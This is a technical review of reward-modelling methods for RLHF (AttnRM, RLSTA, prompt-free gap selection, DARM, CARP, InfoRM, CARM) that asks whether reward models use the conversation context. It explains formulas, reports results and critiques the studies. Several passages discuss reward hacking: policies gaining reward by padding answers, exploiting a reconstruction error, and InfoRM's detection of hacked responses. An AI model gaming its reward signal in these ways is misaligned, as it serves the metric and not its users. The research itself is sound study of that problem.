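The paper's other evidence about attention comes from *RMB*, a benchmark the reward model was not trained on. Dou and colleagues report that the reward model paid more attention to the context when it judged a pair correctly. However, the published values add up to about 100% within the context for both correct and incorrect judgements, so they show how attention was distributed across the conversation, not how much the conversation received in total. When the reward model was wrong, the last tenth of the conversation received a larger share than when it was right, in nearly every group of layers. This agrees with the laptop example, though the pairs it got wrong may have been harder.

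### AttnRM: adding attention to the loss

Dou and colleagues propose a remedy, AttnRM, which keeps the ordinary preference data and adds two terms to the loss. One rewards attention to the relevant parts of the conversation, and the other penalizes concentrating that attention on a few tokens.

Before training, a language model marks the relevant segments of the conversation. Each call gives it the full context, both responses and one segment, and it outputs yes or no. A conversation cut into ten segments takes ten calls, but only once, and the finished reward model doesn't need these calls.

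For each token i in the marked segments, the method computes an attention score

aᵢ = average over layers of (q · kᵢ) / √d,

where q is a vector that represents what the last token is looking for, kᵢ is a vector that represents what token i offers, and d is the length of these vectors. It then computes

Z = average of aᵢ over the marked tokens

J = √(average of (aᵢ − Z)² over the marked tokens).

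Z is the strength of attention and J is its disparity, or standard deviation. (The printed formula for J sums over the layers, but presumably it should average them.) If four tokens have scores of 1, 1, 1 and 1, then Z is 1 and J is 0. If the scores are 4, 0, 0 and 0, Z is still 1 but J is 1.73. Dou and colleagues added the disparity term because reward models trained for strength alone tended to focus on a few tokens that were useful only for the training set.

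With a reward gap of g between the preferred response and the other one, the loss for a pair is

loss = log(1 + exp(−g)) − (λ/2)(Z₁ + Z₂) + (μ/2)(J₁ + J₂),

where the subscripts 1 and 2 stand for the two responses, λ is 0.5 and μ is 0.2. The first term is the usual preference loss. The other two treat the preferred and the rejected response alike, so they can make the reward model look at a segment but can't tell it what to conclude from it. It has to learn that from the preference labels, and pairs whose label depends on an early turn are the ones that HH-RLHF has few of.

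The paper describes aᵢ as softmax attention, but its formula gives the raw score before the softmax, the step that turns scores into percentages. Raising the raw scores of relevant tokens doesn't increase their percentage if all other scores rise equally. In practice, the context's share of attention on a sample from RMB was higher in AttnRM (25% to 41%) than in the standard reward model (11% to 19%, depending on the layers).

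AttnRM also did better on the edited conversations. Its score for the diet advice fell from 2.89 to 1.57 when the advice stopped fitting, and its score for the gaming laptops stayed low, at 1.37 before the edit and 1.41 after. These are the same two hand-picked cases. The paper reports no AttnRM results on the RPR reversals, which would have been the better test at level 1.

### Accuracy on new data and the trained policies

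For their main out-of-distribution accuracy results, Dou and colleagues trained on HH-RLHF and tested on WebGPT (questions answered with the help of a web browser), SHP (replies to Reddit posts) and the two halves of RMB. They compared AttnRM with WARM, which averages the weights of several reward models, and LSAM, which adjusts the training labels to reduce noise.

| | WebGPT | SHP | RMB helpful | RMB harmless | Average |
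|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 60.2% | 52.1% | 56.2% | 66.7% | 58.8% |
| WARM | 62.6% | 53.2% | 57.0% | 67.4% | 60.1% |
| LSAM | 60.8% | 52.9% | 57.4% | 67.9% | 59.8% |
| AttnRM | 62.6% | 54.0% | 58.1% | 68.3% | 60.7% |

AttnRM improved on the standard reward model by about two points on average. WARM, which does not address context, achieved roughly two thirds of that gain. All the reward models score close to chance on SHP. None of these datasets separates the pairs that depend on an early turn from the rest, so the table shows better generalisation but not the reason for it.

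Dou and colleagues used PPO to train a policy with each reward model, then compared the policies on 100 random test prompts per task. GPT-4o judged the answers, which were presented in random order. The table shows how often the policy trained with AttnRM won, tied and lost.

| Task | Against standard | Against WARM | Against LSAM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmlessness | 36 / 44 / 20 | 29 / 53 / 18 | 33 / 46 / 21 |
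| Helpfulness | 38 / 40 / 22 | 24 / 58 / 18 | 19 / 67 / 14 |
| Summaries of Reddit posts | 62 / 9 / 29 | 47 / 11 / 42 | 50 / 8 / 42 |

If two policies were equally good, a split as uneven as 36 to 20 or 38 to 22 would occur about one time in 20, so the dialogue results against the standard reward model are suggestive but not strong. The result for summaries is much clearer, which makes sense because judging a summary requires reading the post, and the relevant text isn't only in its last lines. The 47 wins and 42 losses against WARM, however, are no evidence of a difference.

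Another weakness of the helpfulness results is that the printed instructions for dialogue don't mention helpfulness. They tell GPT-4o to assess the potential harm of the two responses and then say which is better. The instructions for summaries also include a question about harm. GPT-4o had also marked the relevant segments, so its preferences could have influenced both the marking and the judging. This second problem seems minor, because when a small Llama model did the marking instead, the policy still won 63% of the comparisons that weren't ties, compared with 64% with GPT-4o's marking.

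Leaving out parts of the method shows which ones contribute. As before, each percentage below is the share of non-tied comparisons won against the policy from the standard reward model. New prompts come from datasets other than HH-RLHF.

| Version of AttnRM | Prompts from HH-RLHF | New prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Without the strength term | 54.7% | 54.1% |
| Without the disparity term | 56.1% | 62.0% |
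| All context counted as relevant | 57.5% | 62.8% |
| Complete, with GPT-4o | 63.8% | 65.1% |

Most of the benefit on new prompts remains without any marking, so directing attention towards the context helps considerably on its own. However, when Dou and colleagues raised λ from 0.5 to 2, the figure on new prompts fell from 65% to 55%, and they suspect that the reward model then attended too little to the response. All of these experiments use one base model, and they provide little evidence about very long conversations, where losing track of the context is a separate problem. Other methods, such as DARM, try to separate out the prompt's contribution to the score instead of steering attention.

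### How much history a good answer needs

AttnRM assumes that using more of the conversation is better. *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?* (Huang, Choshen and colleagues, February 2026) found that policies often manage well without most of it. Four language models answered the user's messages from the second round on in 350 real chatbot conversations of five to ten rounds, and the study varied how much of the history each model saw. GPT-5 compared each answer with the one the same model gave after seeing the full history.

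With one-sentence summaries of the assistant's earlier replies, or only the last exchange before the current message, the models' answers stayed on topic about as well as with the full history, and quality held up for three of the four models. These shortened versions used roughly an eighth of the text. The standard for "about as well" was fairly lenient, since it allowed a gap of up to 10 percentage points between the confidence intervals. Deleting the whole history made every model's answers much worse.

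The users' messages explain much of this. GPT-5 classed 36.4% of the later messages as new requests that make sense alone, such as a question about Python in the middle of a chat. Another 30.5% followed up on an earlier turn with concrete instructions, like a request for the code in a different language. The remaining 33.1% referred to an earlier turn without specifying what to change, such as a request to reflect on the previous answer.

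Huang and colleagues tested how language models answer, not how reward models score, but their results suggest that a reward model could ignore most of a typical chat and usually be right. This makes the 3.5-point loss in the deletion experiment seem less alarming. Ignoring earlier turns is still unsafe, because an average over ordinary chats gives little weight to the rare conversation in which an allergy or a child in the room came up early on, where a mistake can do the most damage. Although a reward model will seldom need the whole conversation, it should be able to use it.

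The same experiments also showed the opposite problem, that language models can rely too heavily on the conversation, especially on their own earlier replies. One user asked for code using one method, UMAP, and later wanted another, t-SNE, but the model kept a setting that belonged to UMAP. Huang and colleagues used another language model as annotator and found such carry-over in 14% of GPT-5.2's responses. For the flagged responses in the three main categories, they replaced the assistant's earlier turns with unrelated text of the same length and generated new responses. The carry-over disappeared in every case, so the content of those turns caused it, not the length of the history. Rewarding attention to context in general is therefore too crude. The reward should favour answers that respect what the user said, even when the policy's own earlier replies conflict with it.

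### Rewarding the answer to the merged request

In *Breaking Contextual Inertia* (March 2026), Chen, Zhang and colleagues designed a reward with this aim. They call the underlying problem contextual inertia, meaning that a language model sticks to its earlier reasoning when the user adds or corrects information.

One of their examples asks for the total cost of John's physical therapy. Over several turns, the user explains that he went for 6 weeks, twice a week, for 2 hours each time, and finally that an hour costs $125. The answer is 24 hours × $125 = $3,000. But the model had speculated in an earlier reply about insurance covering 80%, and in its last reply it treats that coverage as a fact and answers $600.

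When conditions arrived one at a time, accuracy fell by more than 20% on average compared with a single complete prompt. The drop was below 7% when the models had eight attempts and needed only one correct answer, so they were still able to solve the problems. GPT-4o classified over 70% of the failures in these conversations as caused by earlier replies, and the rest as independent mistakes in the last turn.

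The method, reinforcement learning with single-turn anchors (RLSTA), exploits this difference. The policy sees the conversation as it happened, including its own flawed replies, and writes the final answer. A program then merges everything the user said into one complete prompt, and a frozen copy of the original model, the reference model, calculates how likely it would have been to write the same answer to that prompt. If the answer has n tokens, the anchor reward is

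R_anchor = (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)^(1/n),

where pₜ is the probability that the reference model gives to token t after reading the merged prompt and the answer's previous tokens. The root makes this a geometric mean, so longer answers don't score lower merely because they multiply more probabilities.

The merged prompt about John doesn't mention insurance, so the reference model would give the word a low probability. An answer of four tokens with probability 0.9 each has a reward of 0.9. If one of those tokens has a probability of 0.001 instead, the reward drops to 0.16. In an answer of 100 tokens, the same change would lower the reward only from 0.90 to 0.84. Once the answer has mentioned insurance, repeating it is no longer improbable, because each token's probability takes the previous tokens into account. A single false assumption can therefore have little effect on the reward of a long answer.

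The full reward adds a check of the result:

R = R_correct + R_anchor / 8.

R_correct is 1 for the right final answer and 0 otherwise. The training algorithm, GRPO, samples eight answers to each conversation and reinforces those with above-average reward for the group. Dividing by eight ensures that a correct answer is above average if at least one of the others is wrong. When all eight are right or all eight are wrong, R_correct is the same for every answer, so only the anchor can separate them.

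The method computes the reward from the reference model's probabilities, without a trained reward model or preference pairs, so the reward can't inherit any annotator preference for length or bold type. It also necessarily depends on the user's earlier turns, because changing a condition changes the merged prompt. However, the reward measures how natural an answer is for the reference model, which may assign high probability to a wrong answer.

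Chen and colleagues address this last problem by filtering the data. They keep a conversation for training only if the model answers correctly more often with the merged prompt than with the conversation, which leaves cases where the anchor is the better guide. They started from 800 school mathematics problems in the *GSM8K* dataset, which GPT-4o had split into pieces of information. In some conversations the user adds the conditions one by one. In others the user first gives a complete problem with wrong values and then corrects them. After filtering, only 500 or 600 conversations remained for each model.

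### Results with single-turn anchors

Chen and colleagues trained four small open models and compared RLSTA with three standard methods on the same kind of data. Supervised fine-tuning trains the model to imitate correct answers, and DPO trains it to prefer a correct answer to its own wrong one. The third method, GRPO with only the correctness check, is the most informative comparison because it lacks only RLSTA's anchor. The table gives the average accuracy over three tasks: mathematics with added conditions, mathematics with corrections, and programming with added conditions.

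| | Qwen2.5 3B | Qwen2.5 7B | Qwen3 4B | Llama 3.2 3B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 43.9% | 54.0% | 65.2% | 39.8% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 42.7% | 58.1% | 69.3% | 42.1% |
| DPO | 43.9% | 48.9% | 66.7% | 37.5% |
| GRPO, correctness only | 52.0% | 65.9% | 73.1% | 47.3% |
| RLSTA | 57.2% | 67.6% | 78.4% | 49.8% |

More than half of the improvement in every model comes from reinforcement learning on multi-turn problems with a correctness check. The anchor adds another 2 to 5 points. On average, it helps most in mathematics with added conditions, by about 6 points, but it also adds about 4 points in programming, which was not in the training data. With Qwen2.5 3B, GRPO lowered programming accuracy from 22.0% to 19.0%, while RLSTA raised it to 25.6%. In one case the anchor didn't help. On mathematics with corrections, Qwen2.5 7B scored 83.6% with GRPO and 82.2% with RLSTA.

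After training with RLSTA, the models' final answers still resembled their previous replies when the history was good, but much less when it was misleading, so the models had learned to discard bad history without discarding all history. Accuracy on single complete prompts hardly changed. The improvement also carried over to conversations that mixed the two patterns. When users stated all the conditions incorrectly and then corrected them one by one, Qwen3 4B improved from 57% to 86%.

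Two alternative methods change how the policy responds to missing information. RLAAR rewards it for withholding an answer, and CollabLLM trains it to ask for the information. On Qwen2.5 7B, RLAAR retained 76% of single-prompt accuracy in multi-turn conversations, according to its own paper. RLSTA retained 74% on the same model, or 77% when the system prompt included an instruction to abstain if necessary. CollabLLM did not improve multi-turn accuracy on these tasks. Neither RLAAR nor CollabLLM suits conversations in which the user corrects an earlier mistake, because no information seemed to be missing when the model first answered.

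Chen and colleagues also removed the correctness check from the reward and found that the anchor alone did about as well as the full method. This matters for ordinary dialogue, where there is usually no right answer to check. But the filter had used right answers to choose the training conversations. Without either the check or the filter, accuracy fell to about the level GRPO reached with the check on the same unfiltered data. That is a good result for a reward that needs no labels, but it was shown only on mathematics problems, where likely answers tend to be the correct ones.

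Merging the request is difficult in open conversation. The user in these experiments volunteers every condition as a self-contained fact. Real users also write messages like "make the second paragraph shorter", and about a third of the later messages that Huang and colleagues classified refer back without concrete instructions. Joining the user's messages doesn't produce a complete prompt when the missing information is in the assistant's reply. A developer would have to include that reply too, along with any mistakes it contains.

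## Separating what the score owes to the prompt

RLSTA ties the reward to the user's words by design, but it has no trained reward model. Developers who want to keep a trained reward model need to know how much of each score comes from the prompt and how much from the response alone. Three methods from 2025 and 2026 measure this and use the measurement during training, instead of steering attention as AttnRM does.

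### Swapping the prompt

Mao and colleagues tested QRM-Llama3-8B, a public reward model with high benchmark scores, on two of its training datasets. For each pair of responses, they compared the reward gap under the true prompt with the gaps under random prompts. A random prompt usually suits neither response, so if the rewards depended on how well each response answered the prompt, the gaps should have shrunk to nearly zero. Instead, they stayed centred near their original values.

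The gaps varied somewhat from prompt to prompt, so the prompt had some effect on the model's scores. The model had also seen these responses in training and may have memorised which ones won, so its preferences might depend more on the prompt when the responses are new. A bigger problem is that the swap test measures how much of a preference stays the same when the prompt changes, but has no human baseline for how much should. A person who reads two answers under the wrong prompt may still prefer the clear and accurate one to the muddled one.

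### Splitting a reward gap in two

Mao and colleagues treat the score as the sum of the prompt-free reward and a prompt-related part, which depends on both the prompt and the response. The reward gap then splits in the same way:

g(x) = g_related(x) + d

Here g(x) is the gap between two given responses under prompt x, and d is the prompt-free gap, which is the same for every prompt.

A few extreme values can distort the obvious estimate of d, which is the mean gap over many prompts. In the paper's example, one response scores a million points higher than the other under one prompt in a thousand and one point lower under the rest. The mean gap is about 999 points in its favour, although the other response scores higher under 99.9% of prompts.

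Mao and colleagues therefore average probabilities. The sigmoid function, σ(g) = 1/(1 + exp(−g)), turns a reward gap into the Bradley-Terry probability that the first response wins. The prompt-free gap is the value of d for which

average over prompts of σ(g(x) − d) = 1/2.

Subtracting d from the score gap under each prompt makes the two responses equally likely to be preferred, on average across prompts. For example, if the gaps under three equally likely prompts are 3, 2 and −1, then d ≈ 1.53.

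| Reward gap | Gap minus d | Probability that the first response wins |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.47 | 81% |
| 2 | 0.47 | 62% |
| −1 | −2.53 | 7% |

The three probabilities average 50%. The plain mean of the gaps is 1.33, which is lower than d because the mean counts the dissenting prompt's gap in full. The sigmoid flattens for large gaps, so an extreme gap has less influence on d. If the last gap were −100, the mean would drop to about −32, but d would fall only to 1.34.

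There is no formula for d, but a binary search finds it quickly because the average probability always falls as d rises. If the gaps can only lie between −5 and 5, the search starts at the midpoint, 0, where the average is 70%. That is too high, so d must be larger. At 2.5 the average is 34%, so d must be smaller, and at 1.25 it is 54%. Ten steps narrow d to within 0.01. The search needs no additional model, but the reward model has to score both responses under every sampled prompt.

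### Where the one half comes from

The condition has a justification in information theory. Mutual information (MI) measures how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another, and it is zero when the two are independent. Mao and colleagues define four random preference labels, each of which works like the toss of a weighted coin:

- W follows the full reward gap under the actual prompt.
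- W̃ follows the reward model's preference averaged over prompts.
- Z follows the prompt-related gap.
- Z̃ follows the prompt-free gap.

They then require that

MI(Z, W̃) = 0 and MI(Z̃, W̃) = MI(Z̃, W).

The condition on Z means that the prompt-related label gives no information about the average preference. The condition on Z̃ means that the prompt-free label gives no more information about the full preference than about the average one. This second condition always holds if d depends only on the responses.

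These two conditions also allow a useless solution. If the prompt-related gap were always infinite, Z would always equal 1, and a constant has no mutual information with anything. Mao and colleagues therefore also maximise the entropy (uncertainty) of Z, which is highest when both outcomes are equally likely. They prove that setting the average probability to one half for every pair of responses meets all the requirements.

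Other solutions would also meet the requirements, which only constrain averages over the whole dataset. For example, the prompt-related part could give the first response a 60% probability of being preferred in half the pairs and 40% in the others, as long as these probabilities were unrelated to the average preference. Using 50% for every pair is sensible, but the theory doesn't require it.

The choice of prompts to average over matters more in practice. In theory, each prompt should count in proportion to how likely it is to have produced these two responses. If a language model wrote the responses and its probabilities are available, one can calculate these weights directly, but they are extremely uneven. If each token of a 200-token answer is only 10% less likely under another prompt, the whole answer is more than a billion times less likely. The true prompt then gets practically all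 the weight, and d becomes equal to the full reward gap.

For other datasets, Mao and colleagues give the true prompt a fixed weight p and divide the remaining weight equally among the random prompts. If the gap of 3 in the example is the one for the true prompt, d rises from 1.53 to 2.01 when p is one half. When p is 1, d is 3 and the method treats the entire preference as prompt-free, which they describe as a pessimistic estimate. The measured prompt-free gap therefore depends partly on the developer's choice of p.

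### Training on pairs with a small prompt-free gap

Mao and colleagues use d to decide which preference pairs to train on at each point in training. They calculate d by subtracting the rejected response's score from the preferred one's, so a positive d means the reward model already favours the preferred response regardless of the prompt.

For the reward model that always ranks camomile tea above espresso by 3 points, d is 3 when the prompt asks for a drink that helps with sleep and annotators preferred tea. It is −3 when the prompt asks for a drink that keeps the user awake and they preferred espresso. The method postpones the sleep pair and trains on the other. Ordinary training only ensures that the full gap grows, and the growth may come from the part that depends on the prompt or the part that doesn't. When d is low, growth in either part helps, because the model either learns something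 about the prompt or becomes less biased. When d is high, more training may just strengthen the bias.

After each training update, a clustering algorithm divides the recent values of d into two groups, and the threshold between low and high values moves part of the way towards the border between those groups. Pairs above the threshold go back into the pool, where the program can draw them again a limited number of times.

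This method can only select from pairs already in the dataset. If the dataset contains no request for which espresso wins, the model never learns to reverse its preference. The method also resembles the simpler one of training more on any pair with a small or negative full gap, because the model hasn't learned that pair yet. The two become identical as p approaches 1. Mao and colleagues discuss the simpler method but don't compare theirs with it, so it is unclear how much of the benefit comes from separating out the prompt.

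### Two deliberately flawed datasets

To check that d detects what it should, Mao and colleagues built two flawed datasets from SHP and trained a one-billion-parameter reward model on each.

In one dataset, the preferred response was the longer one in 80% of pairs. Under ordinary training, d rose quickly for these pairs and fell for the other 20%, as one would expect if the model had learned to favour length. With selection, d stayed close to zero for most pairs while the prompt-related gaps grew. Average accuracy on RewardBench rose from 50.6% to 55.8%, but accuracy in the hard chat section rose only from 29.8% to 31.1%, still far below chance.

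The other dataset contained contradictory pairs. For half of the original pairs, Mao and colleagues added a copy with the labels reversed and an extra sentence in the prompt. This sentence was an instruction to make the response as short as possible if the originally preferred response was longer, and as long as possible otherwise. A model that uses the prompt can get both versions right.

With ordinary training on this dataset, the reward model came to generally prefer the responses that annotators had originally rejected. Its RewardBench average was 46.4%, compared with 52.0% when it was trained without the copies. Selection brought the average back to 51.6%. Mao and colleagues explain that their method prioritizes the original pairs, which are harder to learn than the copies. In their plots, both kinds of pairs ended up with large prompt-related gaps. But the benchmark result shows only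 that the contradictory pairs did little harm with selection, not that the model gained anything from them.

### Accuracy and policies

The main experiments used 300,000 ordinary preference pairs. The table shows RewardBench accuracy, averaged over three training runs, for reward models built from the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.

| | Chat | Hard chat | Safety | Reasoning | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
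| Ordinary | 93% | 50% | 67% | 78% | 72% |
| RRM | 95% | 56% | 75% | 82% | 77% |
| Selection by prompt-free gap | 96% | 59% | 81% | 89% | 82% |

With a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model, the averages were 66%, 70% and 75%. Mao and colleagues suggest that their method does better than RRM because it uses mismatched prompts only to measure the reward model, while RRM also trains on them, using labels that did not come from annotators.

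The gains over RRM are largest in safety and reasoning. A reward model can often recognise the buggy code in the reasoning section without using the prompt. Hard chat, which depends more on the prompt, improved by only 3 points over RRM. The accuracy figures are therefore good evidence that the reward model is better, but weaker evidence that it uses the prompt. Repeating the swap test on these reward models would have shown whether they do, but the paper reports that test only for QRM-Llama3-8B.

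Mao and colleagues used SHP to train the reward models for the policies. Each cell shows the length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2, followed by the plain win rate.

| Policy | Ordinary | RRM | Selection by prompt-free gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 30.5% / 38.8% | 39.5% / 40.9% | 40.6% / 42.3% |
| Best of 4 | 33.2% / 42.5% | 35.3% / 38.4% | 38.5% / 45.0% |
| Best of 32 | 35.8% / 45.1% | 41.1% / 44.9% | 44.7% / 48.3% |

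Unlike RRM, selection raised the plain win rate in every row, so shorter answers don't fully explain the improvement. Selection beat RRM with DPO by about one point, which is no larger than the variation between training runs.

On MT-Bench, the DPO policy scored 0.6 higher than with ordinary training on the first question (8.44 against 7.83) and 1.5 higher on the follow-up (8.03 against 6.51). Follow-up questions refer to the first exchange, so a policy that makes more use of its context should improve more on them. RRM also improved follow-up answers more than first answers, though its follow-up gain was smaller (to 7.46).

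### DARM: rewarding sensitivity to context

Unlike selection by prompt-free gap, *DARM* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) changes the loss. The paper attributes the neglect of context to pairs in which quality hardly depends on it. If one response is a clear explanation and the other breaks off mid-sentence, the first is obviously better under almost any prompt, and such pairs encourage the reward model to judge by the response alone.

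DARM adds a term to the loss that raises the conditional mutual information between the context X and the reward R, given the response Y. By definition,

MI(X, R | Y) = H(R | Y) − H(R | X, Y),

where H is entropy. A reward model normally gives the same score every time it sees the same context and response, so nothing is uncertain once both are known and the last term is zero. What remains is how much a response's score varies from one context to another. If camomile tea scores 1.5 both for a request to sleep and for an equally likely request to stay awake, the quantity is zero. If it scores 1.5 for one and −1.5 for the other, the quantity is one bit, the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question.

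A term of this kind doesn't determine which way the reward model's score should change. Giving tea −1.5 for sleep and 1.5 for staying awake would also yield one bit, so the direction has to come from the preference labels. Irrelevant changes can also raise the quantity. For example, lowering the score whenever the prompt contains a typo would raise it, but would make the reward model less stable at level 2.

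A reward model's scores can vary with the context without changing how it ranks responses. For example, the model could add 2 points to every response whenever the user asks about sleep, which would leave the gaps between scores unchanged. The Bradley-Terry loss doesn't prevent this, since it depends only on the gap between the two scores. A method that rewards sensitivity to context therefore needs some protection against this, such as measuring how the gap varies with context instead of how individual scores vary.

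Liu, Zhang and colleagues report that DARM scores responses more accurately and consistently than strong baselines, on both familiar and out-of-distribution data, and that policies trained with it are better aligned. If that holds up, the labels seem to provide enough direction to make the added sensitivity useful.

### Reconstructing the prompt from the response

Another approach is to test how well the response reveals what the user wanted. The question is easy to guess from an answer about removing wine stains, but not from a page of compliments and general advice. Lu, Yang and colleagues (2026) built a method called CARP on this idea in *Robust Reward Modeling for Large Language Models via Causal Decomposition*.

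They started with 20,000 prompts and collected four responses to each, three of them from different language models. For every response, a sparse autoencoder produced a list of numbers. This is a network that describes a language model's internal state by a small number of active features, in this case the strongest 192. Lu and colleagues then trained a linear decoder to predict the prompt's embedding, a vector that represents its meaning, from these features. If u is the list of features and x the embedding, the reconstruction error is

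s = ‖Lu + b − x‖²,

where L and b are what the decoder learns. A low error means that the response strongly reflects its prompt.

The four responses share a request but differ in length, tone and format, so the decoder does best by relying on what they have in common. Lu and colleagues prove that style has little influence under certain assumptions, one of which is that style is independent of the prompt. That assumption is doubtful for real responses, because a request for code leads to code blocks and a sad message leads to a gentle tone. Some of what the proof treats as style is therefore part of answering well.

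The test compared 300 preferred responses with versions that a language model had rewritten to be longer or more flattering. The decoder's error was lower on the original in 87.7% of cases. With only one response per prompt in training, the figure was 79.3%, and using four times as many prompts raised it only to 83.3%. Several responses to the same prompt are therefore more useful for training than the same number of responses to different prompts.

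The decoder picked the preferred response over the rejected one only 48.7% of the time, no better than guessing. Lu and colleagues see this as a sign that the error provides information that the human labels don't. It also means that the error is almost no help in judging which of two ordinary responses is better. It can discourage padding and flattery, but the reward model still has to learn quality from the labels.

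### How the reconstruction error enters the loss

For a preferred response with error s₁ and a rejected one with error s₂, CARP uses the loss

loss = log(1 + exp(−[g + k(s₁ − s₂)])),

where g is the reward gap and k is the weight of the errors. Suppose g is 3, which normally gives a loss of 0.05. If the preferred response reflects the prompt better and k(s₁ − s₂) is −2, the loss rises to 0.31 and training keeps widening the gap. If the preferred response reflects the prompt less well and the term is +2, the loss falls to 0.007 and training largely leaves the pair alone. The finished reward model doesn't need the decoder, because it has learned to lower the scores of responses with high errors.

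The weight k is 64,000 for the 9-billion-parameter model, so even a difference of 0.0001 between the errors shifts the gap by 6.4 points. When the reward gap is zero, the loss is 6.4 if the shift favours the rejected response and 0.002 if it favours the preferred one. These values suggest that CARP works much like data selection, since it trains hard on pairs in which the preferred response reflects the prompt better and nearly ignores many of the others.

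That is dangerous when the user asks for something harmful. A good response to a request for bomb-making instructions is a refusal, which may reveal less about the request than the instructions would. CARP therefore drops the error term and uses the ordinary loss when the preferred response's error exceeds the other response's by more than 0.005. This affects about 7% of the training pairs.

Lu and colleagues trained reward models on 70,000 preference pairs and tested them on RewardBench.

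| Gemma 2 | Reward model | Chat | Hard chat | Safety | Reasoning | Weighted average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9B | Ordinary | 96.4% | 63.4% | 89.7% | 82.9% | 83.2% |
| 9B | RRM | 97.2% | 68.0% | 81.0% | 91.4% | 85.9% |
| 9B | CARP | 94.7% | 68.9% | 88.2% | 89.9% | 86.8% |
| 2B | Ordinary | 97.8% | 54.8% | 83.2% | 66.2% | 72.5% |
| 2B | RRM | 96.4% | 57.2% | 68.9% | 79.5% | 75.5% |
| 2B | CARP | 96.9% | 59.0% | 79.1% | 71.6% | 74.5% |

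The paper's headline improvement, from 83.22% to 86.83%, is in the 9B model's weighted average, which counts every comparison equally. With the 2B model, RRM had a higher weighted average than CARP. At both sizes, CARP scored 4 to 5 points higher than ordinary training on hard chat but lower on safety, so the threshold solves only part of the problem with refusals. The CARP results use the best-performing value of k. If Lu and colleagues chose k by its RewardBench score, those results are slightly too high.

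A more direct test compared rewritten versions of the same response. The ordinary 9B model was 50.0% accurate, no better than chance, at distinguishing a long answer from an equally long one that drifted off topic. CARP reached 64.2%. When the two versions differed only in length, the ordinary model scored 24.6% and CARP 48.0%, where 50% would mean that length makes no difference. This is some of the clearest evidence that any of these methods makes a reward model's score depend on whether a response stays on topic, although CARP still missed more than a third of the drifting answers.

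The benefit for policies was small. In best-of-8 selection, the length-controlled win rate rose from 48.3% to 49.9%, and the average answer became about 3% shorter. Lu and colleagues did not train a policy with reinforcement learning, which could exploit the reconstruction error in ways that selection from eight samples can't. For example, an answer that repeats the question before giving a wrong reply would probably have a low error. They acknowledge that a response can be on topic and still false, and that they tested CARP mainly on single-turn prompts.

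### Why compressing the input is different

Information theory also underlies InfoRM, by Miao, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, but it works almost in the opposite direction. DARM tries to increase the information that the reward carries about the context. InfoRM tries to reduce the information that the reward model keeps about its whole input. It passes the input through an information bottleneck, a compressed representation S, and training maximises

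MI(S, preference label) − γ · MI(S, input),

where γ sets how strongly to compress. The representation should keep whatever helps to predict the label and discard the rest.

Compression removes features that are unrelated to people's preferences in the training data, but it doesn't distinguish between the prompt and the response. Length often helps to predict the label, so the objective encourages the model to keep it. If the responses alone predict every label, as in the example with tea and espresso, the prompt adds nothing and the objective encourages the model to discard it. Compression could therefore make a reward model less sensitive to context when few training pairs have labels that depend on it.

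Its main advantage appears during policy training. Miao and colleagues found that reward-hacked responses lie far from the original policy's responses in the compressed space. They measure this with the Mahalanobis distance, which accounts for how widely the normal responses spread in each direction. A response counts as hacked if a normal response would be at least that far away less than, say, 1% of the time. The share of hacked responses serves as a warning sign during training, and penalizing the distance discourages the policy from producing them.

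Miao and colleagues observed the pattern with four language models on 15 datasets. In comparisons judged by GPT-4, InfoRM consistently improved the policies, and the penalty improved them further. This is evidence at level 3, but it comes from detecting unusual responses, not from reading the prompt more closely. The penalty might also discourage unusually good answers, since they too can be far from what the original policy would write.

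### When the same preference is right for every prompt

Some prompt-free reward is useful, although Mao and colleagues want the prompt-free gap to be close to zero. Correct grammar, for example, is better than faulty grammar whether the prompt asks for an email, a recipe or a medical explanation.

The preference for correct grammar has exceptions. A teacher may ask for a sentence with a mistake for pupils to correct, and a novelist may want dialogue in the words of a three-year-old. If the prompt-free gap is 2 in favour of the grammatical response, the reward model gives that response an 88% chance of being better before taking the prompt into account. That is a reasonable starting point, provided the prompt-related gap can drop below −2 when the user asks for a mistake.

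One way to tell a good default from a bad one is to compare it with people's preferences. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) compared reward models and language-model judges with human majorities. The models disagreed with the human majority in 39.4% of all comparisons, and in more than half of those that tested vague language or jargon. These disagreements are better evidence of a fault than the models' preference for structured responses (89.5% of cases) or verbose ones (60.1%), since people might like lists and detail just as much.

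Reward preferences that don't depend on the prompt call for more caution in policy training than in ranking. Such a preference applies to every request, so a policy can gain reward on all of them by learning one behavior. A preference for correct grammar leaves little to exploit, because a text without mistakes can't become more correct. But if a reward model always scores longer answers higher, a policy can keep gaining reward by adding words.

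The swap test could separate these cases if annotators also compared the two responses under the same random prompts as the reward model. If they kept their preference, as they probably would for a clear answer over a garbled one, a constant reward gap would not be a fault. If they became indifferent but the reward model didn't, the gap would measure how much context the model had ignored.

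## CARM: stating the standard by which to judge

The methods in the previous section measure how much of a score depends on the prompt. But if the prompt doesn't specify what makes one response better than another, even a reward model that uses the prompt perfectly has no basis for choosing between them. Pitis, Xiao and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Context-Aware Preference Modeling for Language Models*, argue that this happens often and that developers should state the missing standard. Their context-aware reward model, CARM, takes the standard as input along with the prompt and the response.

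### Labels that hide an assumption

When two people compare the same pair of responses, they may agree only about 65% of the time. Pitis and colleagues attribute much of this disagreement to prompts that don't fully state what the user wants. The better answer to a medical question may depend on whether the user is a doctor, and good advice on etiquette depends on where the user lives. The researchers borrow a distinction from the economist Amartya Sen, who called a value judgement "basic" if it applies under all conceivable circumstances. Many preference labels, perhaps most, are non-basic, because some extra fact about the user would reverse them. Annotators make their own assumptions about what the prompt leaves out, but the dataset records only which response they chose.

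Ordinary training also combines these assumptions in a questionable way. Suppose response 1 is 2 points better than response 2 for 70% of the people who send a prompt, but 10 points worse for the other 30%. On average, response 2 is better by 1.6 points. Yet annotators who represented these people in proportion would choose response 1 about 62% of the time, because each label records the winner but not the margin. A reward model fitted to these labels would therefore rank response 1 first. This corresponds to the Borda rule, a voting method that ranks options by how often they beat the others. A reward model that knew which group the user belonged to could avoid the problem.

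### Misjudging the response or misjudging the context

Pitis and colleagues treat the overall reward gap as an average over the contexts that a prompt might come from. If p(z) is the probability of context z given the prompt, and g(z) is the true reward gap in that context, then

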